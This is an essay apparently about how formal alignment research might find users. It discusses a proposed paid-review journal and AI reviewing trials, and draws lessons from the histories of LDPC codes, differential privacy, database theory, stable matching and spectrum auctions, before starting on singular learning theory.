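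Paying by the page could work badly for formal papers, which often take much longer per page to review than experimental ones. The schedule also excludes appendices, where authors tend to put their proofs, so a reviewer who checked 30 pages of proofs there would earn nothing extra unless the editor judged the review excellent. But the founders say that difficulty could affect the payment, and that they will adjust the scheme as they see how it works. Some good reviewers can't accept money, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could direct the payment to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

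Reviewing might cost about $3,000 a paper on average. The founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%. That seems cheap if it saves even a few readers from wasting a week.

The public summary, called a reviewer abstract, could be the most useful part for readers. In 150 to 500 words, one reviewer describes what an accepted paper achieves, its weaknesses and who should read it. The founders tried this for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on mathematical alignment research. In one abstract, the reviewer called a result about wide neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. The paper's own abstract had not mentioned this.

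In another ODYSSEY paper, Abram Demski asks when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose to keep following it. The reviewer warned that the formalism was dense, that the theorems needed strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He recommended the paper to people interested in that decision theory or in how to compare decision theories. A reader could get much better estimates of p and c from a few minutes with such a summary.

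These examples are probably better than average, since the founders chose them to show the idea's value. The journal will publish reviewer abstracts only for accepted papers, and authors who can't agree on the wording can withdraw. Reviews of worse papers will therefore mostly stay confidential, although they could save readers more time than reviews of accepted ones.

The journal plans to find reviewers by listing manuscripts publicly and letting researchers nominate themselves, as SciPost Physics already does. Editors will still judge the volunteers' expertise, and will usually invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggest. They are also using language models to look for candidates in neighbouring fields. The models suit this task well because they can draw on information about a great many researchers, and an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. The search could also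 bring in people who would otherwise never have come across the paper.

AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received a clearly labelled AI review for less than $1. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine quality measures, especially finding technical errors. But only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 49.4% said it had missed things that humans would catch. Its main weaknesses included judging novelty and significance.

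At ICLR 2025, an AI system gave reviewers private suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

Both trials predate the strongest current models, so AI reviewers can probably do more now. But if their strengths are still similar, they will mostly make it easier to check whether a proof is valid. Readers of formal work tend to doubt its relevance more than its validity, and the journal would still need people who know both the theory and the systems it is supposed to describe to judge that relevance.

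The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, and the only results so far come from ODYSSEY. Its organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract, or about $850 a paper. Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. Authors and reviewers argued very little over the abstracts. These results are encouraging, but there was no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may have mattered as much as the money.

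Paying for a review gets a paper one careful reading, but a theorem needs people to come back to it. The journal could also help with this, because its scope includes counterexamples, refutations of published results, failed attempts at formalisation and syntheses of existing work. A researcher who spends 100 hours working out exactly why an agenda fails could get a citable paper from it, provided the critique makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

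## How formal results found users in theoretical computer science

Reviewers can assess what a theorem is worth to readers now, but some theorems are not used until decades later. Theoretical computer science has good examples of this delay. Its researchers prove theorems about idealised machines, much as alignment theorists prove theorems about idealised agents, and some of the computer science results now affect phones and government statistics.

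### Citation chains from papers to patents

In *The dual frontier* (2017), Ahmadpoor and Jones used citations to link 32 million research articles to 4.8 million US patents. If a patent cites an article directly, the article is one step from patents. If no patent cites it but an article one step away does, it is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% were linked to a later patent, typically in two to four steps. Computer science was among the closest fields, at roughly two steps on average, and mathematics was the furthest, at about five.

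A chain of citations is much weaker evidence of use than an actual user. Suppose each work in a chain has a 50% chance of really depending on the one it cites. The chance that every link is a real dependence is then 25% for a two-step chain and only 3% for a five-step chain. Most papers have several chains, which raises the odds, but the 80% still can't be the share of research that inventors needed. Many users also never appear in patents, such as a statistical office that adopts a method without patenting anything.

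### Papers that wait

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how late recognition comes. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and score the paper by how far it stayed below that line:

B = sum, from publication to the best year, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 19 and 20 citations in year 20 has a B of 190. If it had received five citations a year in years 1 to 19, B would be 19.

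Ke and colleagues found that B, their measure of delayed recognition, varied continuously across 22 million cited papers from all fields, with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme cases. They conclude that late recognition is not exceptional. Many of the most extreme papers were not widely cited until more than 50 years after publication, and physics, chemistry and mathematics produced them at especially high rates. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

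Late citations don't always mean late use, though. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data with many variables, has an "awakening" date of 2002, but statisticians had already used the technique for decades, mostly without citing Pearson.

Papers that get little attention usually don't become highly cited later, either. Among papers with a positive B, about 86% had already fallen to half their peak annual citations or less. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, repeats his earlier finding that a paper's chance of being recognised after a "deep sleep" of very few citations drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Practical content doesn't guarantee early attention either. The sequel, *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), reports that more than half of the late-recognised papers he found in physics,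 chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

### Gallager's codes

Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes were not widely used until more than 30 years after he invented them. In 1948 Claude Shannon had proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that for any transmission rate below it, some code can make errors as rare as you like. But his proof relied on random codes, which nobody could decode in a reasonable time. In his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, Gallager looked for codes that were nearly as good and took much less computation to decode.

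Gallager's low-density parity-check codes are built from simple rules called parity checks. Each check requires a particular group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. "Low-density" means that each group is small. In one of his examples, a block has 20 bits and 15 checks. Each check covers 4 bits, and each bit is in 3 checks.

Suppose one check covers bits 1 to 4, another covers bits 4 to 7, and bits 4 and 5 are lost. The receiver has 1, 0, 1 for the first three bits and 1, 0 for the last two. The second check can't be used yet because two of its bits are missing. The first already has an even number of 1s, so bit 4 must be 0. The second check is now missing only bit 5 and has a single 1 among its other bits, so bit 5 must be 1. When a channel flips bits instead of losing them, the decoder gives each bit a probability of being 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to fit the checks.

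Gallager proved that in typical codes of this kind, with at least three checks per bit, the number of bits separating any two valid blocks grows in proportion to the block's length. An ideal decoder can therefore correct errors in a fixed fraction of the bits, however long the block is. His guarantees were weaker for the decoder people would actually use, which needs less computation.

The codes perform best on blocks of thousands of bits with many rounds of adjustment. This was too demanding for the electronics of the 1960s, so engineers adopted other codes. Michael Tanner generalised Gallager's approach in 1981, but his work also attracted little attention.

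In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came very close to Shannon's limit by repeating decoding steps that each took little computation. They showed this in simulations but had no theorem explaining why the method worked so well. A few years later David MacKay, a physicist by training, and Radford Neal, who worked on statistics and machine learning, rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed on ordinary computers that these could also get close to the limit. Engineers put Gallager's codes into a satellite television standard in the 2000s, then into Wi-Fi, and later into the data channels of 5G.

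An engineer in 1965 was probably right to skip Gallager's thesis. Reading it would have taken about as much effort 30 years later, but by then cheaper chips had made it far more likely to matter. Chip prices weren't the only obstacle, though. Researchers revived the work only after turbo codes succeeded, which suggests that someone who remembered it could have revived it somewhat sooner.

The rediscovery also makes the thesis a weaker example of research that becomes useful long after it is written. MacKay and Neal reached much the same codes by a different route, so engineers might have had them in the 1990s even if Gallager had never written the thesis. In that case, he would deserve credit mainly for the theory, which was already available when the codes were rediscovered.

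Researchers in the 1990s could also test the codes in hours by sending simulated data through a simulated noisy channel and counting the errors. This settled the question of relevance without anyone having to trust the proofs. Most theorems about idealised agents have no comparably quick and decisive test.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy found its first official user within two years. Statistical offices already needed a way to publish useful tables without revealing anyone's answers, and differential privacy addressed that problem. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if you answer too many questions about a dataset too accurately, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of it. Preventing this requires some error in the answers, and the remaining question is how much.

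Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006) answered it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data, so it reveals little about that person. For a count, you can meet this condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|).

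Suppose 40 people on a street have some illness, and the office, using ε = 0.5, might publish 43. The published count will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. Suppose an attacker knows everyone's status except one neighbour's, and thinks the true count is equally likely to be 40 or 41. A published count of 43 is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 41 as if it is 40, so the attacker's suspicion that the neighbour is ill rises from 50% to 62%. No published number could raise it further. The noise doesn't grow with the count, so an error of 6 matters a lot for a count of 40 and hardly at all for 40,000.

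The losses add up, so two tables about the same people, each with ε = 0.5, have a combined ε of at most 1. An office can therefore set a total, called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it plans to publish.

John Abowd, an economist at Cornell, did the most to bring differential privacy to the US Census Bureau. In 2008 he and several computer scientists used a slightly relaxed version of it for OnTheMap, a public tool that shows where workers live and work. Abowd became the bureau's chief scientist in 2016. By then the bureau had begun to worry about Dinur and Nissim's result, and it tested an attack on its published tables from 2010. The attack produced a record for each of about 309 million residents, and 46% of these matched the confidential records exactly on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. After linking the records to commercial data, the bureau confirmed the identities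 of about 17% of the population. Federal law requires the bureau to keep answers confidential, so it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and released the first detailed tables in August 2021.

Many users of census data objected. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that guesses about age and sex would match somebody on a populous block by chance, so the attack looked more successful than it was. They also expected the noise to damage research on small areas. Kenny and colleagues (2021) tested a trial release on redistricting and found that errors in an area's population depended on its racial and partisan make-up. The bureau had to remove negative counts and make its tables agree, and such adjustments can cause this kind of bias. Laplace noise can't cause it alone, because it is as likely to be positive as negative. Alabama sued in 2021 but failed to stop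 the release.

The bureau responded largely by adding less noise. For data about people, ε was 4 in one trial release, 10.3 in a later one and 17.14 in the redistricting tables. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee for the tables as a whole is extremely weak. Defenders can fairly reply that this total is divided among a great many statistics, and that it describes the risk from an attacker who already knows almost everything.

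The theory was still useful to the bureau. The bureau's older method, swapping some households between areas, worked only if the details stayed secret, whereas an office that uses differential privacy can publish its method and let researchers allow for the noise. The bureau still had to compromise between privacy and accuracy when it chose the final ε, and the theorem could only inform that choice. Demographers, who had to work with the consequences, had no say in adopting the new method and little reason to learn the theory until its use threatened their data.

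### How theory and practice drift apart

These two cases leave out the many theorems that competed for the same attention. In *Database Metatheory*, Papadimitriou (1995) looked at all of database theory, including the parts that disappointed him. He pictures an applied science as a network whose nodes, such as researchers or papers, range from product development to very abstract theory. In a healthy field, most theory is within a few links of practice. In a field in crisis, each node may have as many links as before, but theorists mostly link to other theorists and answer questions they posed themselves. The crisis is hard to notice from inside because everyone still has colleagues who read their work.

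Papadimitriou's evidence came from PODS, the leading conference on database theory, which began in 1982. In its first two years, almost all the papers were about the relational model, in which data sits in linked tables, or about handling many simultaneous changes to a database. Logic databases then became the main topic. They can answer recursive queries, such as finding everyone who works under a manager at any level. From 1986 to 1992, the yearly numbers of papers on them were 10, 14, 9, 18, 13, 16 and 14. Papadimitriou suspected that the numbers zigzagged because each programme committee was correcting the excesses of the previous year's committee.

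Adoption in products followed a different pattern. The relational model had changed the whole industry. More than twenty design tools performed some form of normalisation, which organises tables so that a fact such as a customer's address is stored only once. Most products had adopted the simplest methods for handling simultaneous changes, and he suspected that theory had merely justified this choice afterwards. Research on logic databases had produced by far the most papers, yet he knew of no commercial product that used its best ideas for recursive queries.

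So the area with the most follow-up had the fewest users. But 1995 was too early to judge, because the counts at PODS predicted later products somewhat better than early ones. The 1999 version of SQL, the standard database language, added recursive queries, and most major databases now support them. GitHub's CodeQL, a tool that searches software for security flaws, uses a language based on Datalog, the main language of that research.

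Papadimitriou thought it was healthy, in moderation, for theorists to explore problems that practitioners hadn't asked about, partly because this creates unexpected links. Above all, he wanted theorists to check their claims of usefulness as carefully as their proofs. He gave the example of interval graphs, which record the overlaps among intervals on a line. Most papers about them mention applications in genetics and cite the 1962 paper that introduced the idea, and he wondered whether any geneticist had ever used them in this way. Formal alignment papers could easily develop the same habit, each citing the one before it for the claim that their problem matters to safety.

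### Theory that never found users

It is easy to tell an encouraging story about neglected theory by choosing Gallager as the example. To correct for this selection, we would need to trace what became of every paper from, say, one 1990 theory conference. The available data give only rough limits.

Ke and colleagues started with 35.2 million papers and left out the 12.8 million, or 36%, that had no recorded citations. Some of these were too recent to have any. If the 80% that Ahmadpoor and Jones found applies to the rest, about half of all papers are linked to a patent by a citation chain of any length. The 1,000 most extreme late successes are about 1 in 35,000 of the original papers. The top 1% of cited papers by B, a less demanding standard, are about 1 in 160. These rates are for science as a whole, and mathematics may do better, but they give little reason to expect any particular neglected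 paper to become widely cited later.

Some theoretical results are widely read but not used in practice. Since the late 1980s, theorists have repeatedly improved the best known bound on the time needed to multiply large matrices. The record-holding algorithms would be faster only for matrices too big for any real computer, so programmers use simpler ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects much the same of a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The new algorithm is faster in theory, but only by a tiny power of a logarithm.

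It is also hard to know when a result has failed. Papadimitriou considered a proposed method falsified in a practical sense if nobody followed it up with experiments, though he admitted that the cause could be bad timing, poor exposition or luck. By that standard, Gallager's codes had failed by 1980. Practitioners can sensibly use the standard to decide what to read this year, but they can't use it to tell a useless theorem from one that will become useful later.

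### Too many proofs for trained readers

Unlike formal alignment, theoretical computer science has a large community trained to read its proofs. But even that community is running short of attention, because AI has made proofs easy to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this industrial pollution. Returning to the argument of their 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they warn that unread proofs will overwhelm the few people able to vet them.

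The pressure is clearest at STOC. It received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. The public list of submissions shows 1,665, even with a limit of five per author. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

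STOC's programme committee has 99 members and about 13 weeks between the submission deadline and its decisions. If one careful reading takes 30 hours, reading every paper once would take about 50,000 hours, or 39 hours a week for each member. Outside reviewers will share the work, and many papers need much less time. But papers usually need more than one reader, and most reviewers have other jobs.

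STOC has responded partly by making authors do more of the explaining. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that people stand behind their work. Everyone may use language models if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the problem, the results and the main proof ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

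The conference now asks authors to demonstrate that they understand their proofs, which it could once assume. The rule also moves some of the work of reading from many readers to one author, as distillation does. It could help reviewers, but the videos stay private, so later readers will gain nothing from them directly.

FOCS, the other leading general theory conference, is considering similar changes. After a meeting on 9 November 2026, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio used *FOCS community survey* to ask researchers whether incomprehensible writing should be enough to reject a strong result, and whether the conference should favour new questions and definitions over solutions to famous problems. The second change would reward contributions like the definition Dwork and her colleagues introduced in 2006, which the Census Bureau could eventually use.

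Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results when they came out. He had no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. He also noted that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. An AI system with access to the literature and an engineer's problem could, in principle, have suggested Gallager's codes as soon as chips were cheap enough, before anyone rediscovered them.

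## How formal results found users in economics

Theorists and empirical researchers in economics publish in the same journals, so their citations have been compared, which nobody has done for alignment. Economists have also used theorems to help design real markets, including one for junior doctors and one for radio spectrum.

### The changing place of theory

In *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2012) sorted 748 articles by method. He drew them from three leading American journals, using one year from each of six decades.

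| Year | Pure theory | Data the authors collected | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 50.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 1973 | 54.6% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 1983 | 57.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1993 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 2003 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 3.7% |
| 2011 | 19.1% | 34.0% | 8.2% |

The remaining articles used simulations or ready-made data. The number of theory papers fell from about 72 in 1983 to 28 in 2011. In agent foundations, by contrast, the number of conference papers held steady, and their share fell because the number of other papers grew.

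Hamermesh suggested that computers and the internet had made original data much cheaper to assemble. He also wondered whether theory had become so abstruse that editors thought few of their readers could follow it. He didn't test either idea. His update, *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025), covered 248 articles from 2024 and found that the decline of pure theory had stopped. Over half of those articles were based on original data.

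Theorists kept writing, though. In *Economic Research Evolves*, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on hand-labelled papers and used it to classify 134,892 papers from 80 journals. From 1980 to 2015, the share of empirical papers rose only from about 50% to a little over 60%. When they gave more weight to influential journals, it rose from about a third to more than 55%. Theory's share fell mainly in the most prestigious journals, while new specialist journals gave theorists somewhere else to publish.

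*Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2020) estimates that theory papers from the early 1980s got about twice as many citations each as empirical papers of the same age, and that empirical papers caught up around 1995. The 2017 study, which weighted journals differently, put that point at around 2000. Among papers from the same field, journal and year, empirical ones have since been cited more. So a field can read and cite formal work heavily for decades, provided its members learn the mathematics as students.

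The 2020 study also separated two causes of the growth in empirical work's share of citations, which would be very useful to do for alignment. Empirical papers tend to cite each other, so having more of them raises that share even if citing habits stay the same. This accounts for slightly less than half of the growth. The rest came from all kinds of authors, including theorists, citing more empirical work. Angrist and colleagues think they did so because empirical research became more credible. Angrist isn't a neutral judge, since he helped develop the methods they credit, but the timing fits their explanation.

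They then looked at citations from 16 other disciplines. Theory gets 37% of these, close to its share of about 40% within economics. After adjusting for factors such as length and the journal's standing, an empirical paper gets about 68% more citations from other social sciences than a theoretical one, but about 42% fewer from mathematical fields such as computer science and operations research. Computer scientists mostly cite game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. If alignment is similar, formal papers will find outside readers more easily among people who already prove theorems than among those who study how AI affects society.

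More recent counts are less favourable to theory. *Network analysis of "top-five" economics journals* (Galofré-Vilà, 2026) sorted 7,628 articles from 2000 to 2024 into ten fields. Microeconomics, which is mostly theoretical, had the lowest average, with 114 citations per article, and development economics had the highest, with 205. Microeconomics came last even though it has been shrinking, so its articles are probably older on average and have had more time to collect citations. This is only indirect evidence about theory, because the paper sorted articles by field, not by method.

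Biddle and Hamermesh found that applied microeconomists had partly abandoned theory by 2007–08, yet employers still paid theorists a premium. A discipline can therefore keep rewarding formal work after many of its members stop using it.

### Deferred acceptance

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a short paper about matching students to colleges, or men to women, when each side has preferences about the other. They called a matching stable if no student and college, or man and woman, would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

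Here is an example with three doctors and three hospitals that have one post each. The preferences come from *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007), where they belong to men and women.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cal | X | Y | Z |
| Hospital X | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| Hospital Y | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| Hospital Z | Ana | Ben | Cal |

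Each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital tentatively keeps the best application it has received so far and rejects the others. Rejected doctors then apply to their next choice.

1. Ana applies to Y, and Ben and Cal apply to X. X keeps Ben and rejects Cal.
2. Cal applies to Y, which prefers him to Ana and rejects her.
3. Ana applies to X, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
4. Ben applies to Y, which prefers Cal and rejects him.
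5. Ben applies to Z, which has nobody else.

Nobody has more applications to make, so the hospitals accept the doctors they are holding. Ana goes to X, Ben to Z and Cal to Y. Ana would prefer Y, but Y prefers Cal. Cal would prefer X, but X prefers Ana. Ben would prefer either X or Y, but both prefer the doctor they have.

The general proof is hardly longer. The procedure must end, because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice. If a doctor prefers some hospital to the one they got, they have already applied there and been rejected for a doctor it preferred. Hospitals only replace a doctor with one they prefer, so that hospital still ends up with someone it prefers to the doctor it rejected.

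Stability can keep people from getting their first choice. If Ana and Cal swapped, both would get their first choice and Ben would be no worse off. But X would have Cal, its last choice, and Ben would much rather be at X than at Z, so Ben and X could ignore the matching and make their own deal. In his Nobel lecture, Roth says that people shouldn't be able to do better by going outside the marketplace, which is why a market designer cares about stability.

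The outcome can also depend on which side proposes. Suppose there are only two doctors, Ana and Ben, and two hospitals, X and Y. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. Everyone on the side that proposes gets their first choice. Gale and Shapley proved that the proposing side always gets its best possible stable matching. Later theorists proved that when doctors propose, they can never gain by lying about their preferences. Hospitals sometimes can in that case. In this example, X would get Ben if it declared Ana unacceptable.

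### Use before the theorem

American hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure for ten years when Gale and Shapley published. Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, traces how they arrived at it. Hospitals competed for interns by hiring them earlier and earlier, and by 1944 they were hiring two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a fixed date. Hospitals then pressed students to answer offers immediately, before better ones could arrive. In 1949 the medical schools proposed sending offers by telegram at 12:01 a.m. and giving students until noon to reply, but the hospitals' association rejected the wait as too long.

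So the medical associations tried a central clearinghouse, where students and hospitals would send ranked lists. Students noticed that the first algorithm could penalise anyone who ranked an ambitious choice first. The organisers replaced it before the first real match, for 1951–52, but thought the change too minor to publicise widely. Participation was voluntary, and in the early years more than 95% of eligible students and hospitals joined.

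The published literature therefore described the wrong algorithm. In 1972 Elliott Peranson, whose job was to propose a similar match for medical school admissions, read about the discarded version and saw that it didn't work. He and a colleague reinvented deferred acceptance, and later learned that the hospitals already had it. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a history on a personal blog, Gale wrote to the organisers in 1975 to ask whether they were using his and Shapley's optimal solution. Roth proved in his 1984 paper that the hospitals' algorithm always produced the stable matching that was best for hospitals.

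The theorem therefore explained a success that practitioners had reached by trial and error. It was still valuable because it identified stability as the feature to keep. British health regions had copied the American idea in the 1960s without knowing the algorithm, so each devised its own procedure. Roth found that most of the unstable procedures failed and the stable ones survived. The regions also differed in other ways, so he and John Kagel compared stable and unstable procedures in laboratory experiments.

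### From the theorem to working markets

By 1995 many students suspected that the match favoured hospitals, and its organisers asked Roth to direct a redesign. The simple theorem no longer fitted the market because more than a thousand participants a year were in couples who wanted jobs near each other, and Roth had shown in 1984 that a stable matching might not exist with couples. He later noted that the counterexamples were the only results from his and Marilda Sotomayor's book on matching that applied directly.

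Roth and Peranson built an algorithm in which doctors propose to hospitals and couples rank pairs of jobs. When one partner loses a place, the other may have to give theirs up, which can leave a hospital wanting someone it rejected earlier. The algorithm keeps a list of such problems and tries to repair them one at a time. No theorem guaranteed this would work, but it has nearly always found a stable matching. Tests on past years' lists showed that having doctors propose instead of hospitals would change the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. The match has used the new design since 1998, and over three dozen other labour markets had adopted it by 2007.

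Small departures from the theory can matter a lot. American clinical psychologists were once hired by telephone under rules much like deferred acceptance, with candidates holding one offer at a time. But the market closed at 4 p.m., before employers had finished making offers, so they asked candidates to promise in advance to accept. The profession eventually moved to a clearinghouse.

New York and Boston later adapted deferred acceptance to assign children to public schools. One attraction is that officials can tell families to rank schools honestly. In one year's New York data, Roth and his colleagues found that further trades could have given up to 6,000 of about 90,000 students a school they preferred, without hurting other students. They also proved that no procedure that improves on deferred acceptance for students can guarantee that honest ranking is in every student's interest. Officials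 could learn from the theorem that they would have to give up this guarantee to get such an improvement, but they still had to judge whether it was worth it.

Kidney exchange began from another procedure that Gale devised. Patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors in a cycle. A cycle of six pairs would need twelve operations at about the same time, so designers moved towards shorter exchanges. *Market Design* (Kojima, Shi and Vohra, 2017) also lists allocating university courses among the uses of matching theory.

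By 2007 one index listed 436 citations of Gale and Shapley's paper, 345 of them from after 1990. The rate rose from about three a year in the first 28 years to about 20 a year afterwards. Someone judging the paper by its citations in 1980 would have badly underestimated it, since thousands of doctors were already getting jobs through the procedure it described.

### The spectrum auctions of 1994

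The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to give away radio licences through hearings and lotteries. In August 1993 Congress told it to hold auctions instead and gave it less than a year to begin. Telephone companies hired auction theorists to propose rules, and the FCC hired another theorist, John McMillan, to help assess the proposals. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, and Preston McAfee, working for another company, proposed similar designs, in which the FCC would sell many licences at once, in rounds, and keep bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid.

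There was a good theoretical reason for open bidding. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to any company, and three companies estimate its value at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. In a sealed-bid auction, the most optimistic company is likely to win and may pay too much. Bidders who know about this "winner's curse" bid cautiously. In an open auction, they can see when rivals drop out, correct their estimates and bid with more confidence. Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1982 that, under certain assumptions, open auctions raise at least as much money on average as sealed ones. Angrist and colleagues found that the 1982 paper was one of the ten most cited economics papers of the 1980s.

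But that theorem is about selling one item. The FCC was selling many licences, and a licence for one region could be worth more to a company that also held the licence for the region next door. No theorem identified the best auction for that case, and theorists working for different companies recommended different rules. Milgrom and Wilson worried that bidders would wait to see what others did, so they added an activity rule, under which companies that didn't bid enough lost the right to bid later. The FCC also had to choose deposits, minimum bid increases and penalties for withdrawing. Charles Plott and colleagues at Caltech ran trial auctions with paid participants to test the rules and look for faults in the software. The FCC decided against letting companies bid on packages of licences, partly because it looked too complicated to run in time.

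The FCC's first spectrum auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for about $617 million. In a later auction, the FCC let small companies pay in instalments. They bid about $10 billion, and several of the biggest winners went bankrupt. The bidding rules had worked more or less as intended, but the credit terms encouraged companies to promise money they didn't have.

### Economists as engineers

Roth drew on both cases in his 2002 article *The Economist as Engineer*, which compared market design to building bridges. The basic physics of a suspension bridge is simple and elegant, but an engineer also has to consider metal fatigue, soil and wind, and often has to study them with models and computation because no neat formula covers them. Roth argued that economists needed to develop similar practical knowledge through experiments and computer simulation, and to publish it in their journals so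 that each designer wouldn't have to rediscover it.

On this view, a theorem may get little engagement because no one has done the intermediate work of turning it into something people can use. It would be unreasonable to expect the FCC to read Milgrom and Weber and work out an activity rule.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objects to judging theory by its uses. He compares economic models to fables, which can sharpen how we think about a situation without showing us what to do in it. He doubts that game theorists give better practical advice than other intelligent people. He would presumably say that Gale and Shapley's paper was as good in 1963, when apparently nobody was using it, as it is now.

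Rubinstein is right that insight has value in itself, and the hospitals' success before 1962 supports some of his doubts about advice. But formal alignment researchers can use only part of his defence. Many of them ask for money and talented people on the grounds that their work will reduce a danger, and funders can reasonably ask how. The researchers could still answer that a theorem helps mainly by clarifying what people should worry about, but then they should show that it has changed somebody's thinking.

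### How alignment compares

Formal alignment research has potential clients in AI companies, which want models that do what users intend, and governments, which want to know which models are dangerous. But the medical associations brought Roth a fairly specific complaint about a procedure they controlled, whereas an AI company is more likely to ask whether a particular model is safe to release. Few theorems about idealised agents are relevant to that question.

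AI companies also face decision dates, since they release new models often and several have promised to test for dangerous capabilities first. Deadlines helped theorists in 1994 because the relevant theory already existed. They help someone like Altair much less, because Altair doesn't have a theory ready yet and a company with a release next month will use whatever tests it already has.

Roth could run a new algorithm on last year's lists and see exactly who would have got a different job. Alignment researchers have plenty of data on how current models fail, as the experiment with insecure code shows, but none on superhuman systems that people can no longer supervise, which are the ones many formal researchers care about most.

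Alignment most clearly lacks people paid to adapt a theorem to a company's system and stay until it works. Distillers explain theorems to readers, and the Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers to judge them, but neither job includes this work. Dealing with couples in the match took both Peranson's knowledge of how matches ran and Roth's knowledge of the theory. Some alignment theorists work at AI companies, so this gap would probably be the easiest to close.

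Economists also had an advantage that funding can't easily provide. A market designer can often write rules that make a theorem's assumptions true, for instance by having a computer process every application until none are left. Developers can't give a trained neural network the goals or beliefs that a theorem assumes just by writing a rule. Formal work on procedures that developers control, such as rules for a debate between two AI systems, is closer to market design in this respect, although the systems may still not behave as the theorem requires.

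## Three formal alignment results and who used them

Experimenters have taken up two formal lines of alignment research, singular learning theory and debate. Almost nobody has applied logical induction, although it greatly impressed the expert who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy in 2017.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistics, well before anyone applied it to alignment. It applies to models that textbook statistics doesn't handle, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce identical behavior.

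Watanabe's central formula describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. For a large number of examples n, and leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

F is the free energy of a region of parameter space, L is the lowest loss (average error per example) in that region, and λ is the region's learning coefficient. The learner assigns most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy.

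*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that, near a minimum, the volume of settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter valley is ten times as wide.

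An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2, but a singular one can have a much smaller λ. For example, suppose a model with parameters a and b predicts y = abx, and the right answer is always 0. The model is correct whenever a or b is 0, and its λ is 1/2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters has λ = 1.

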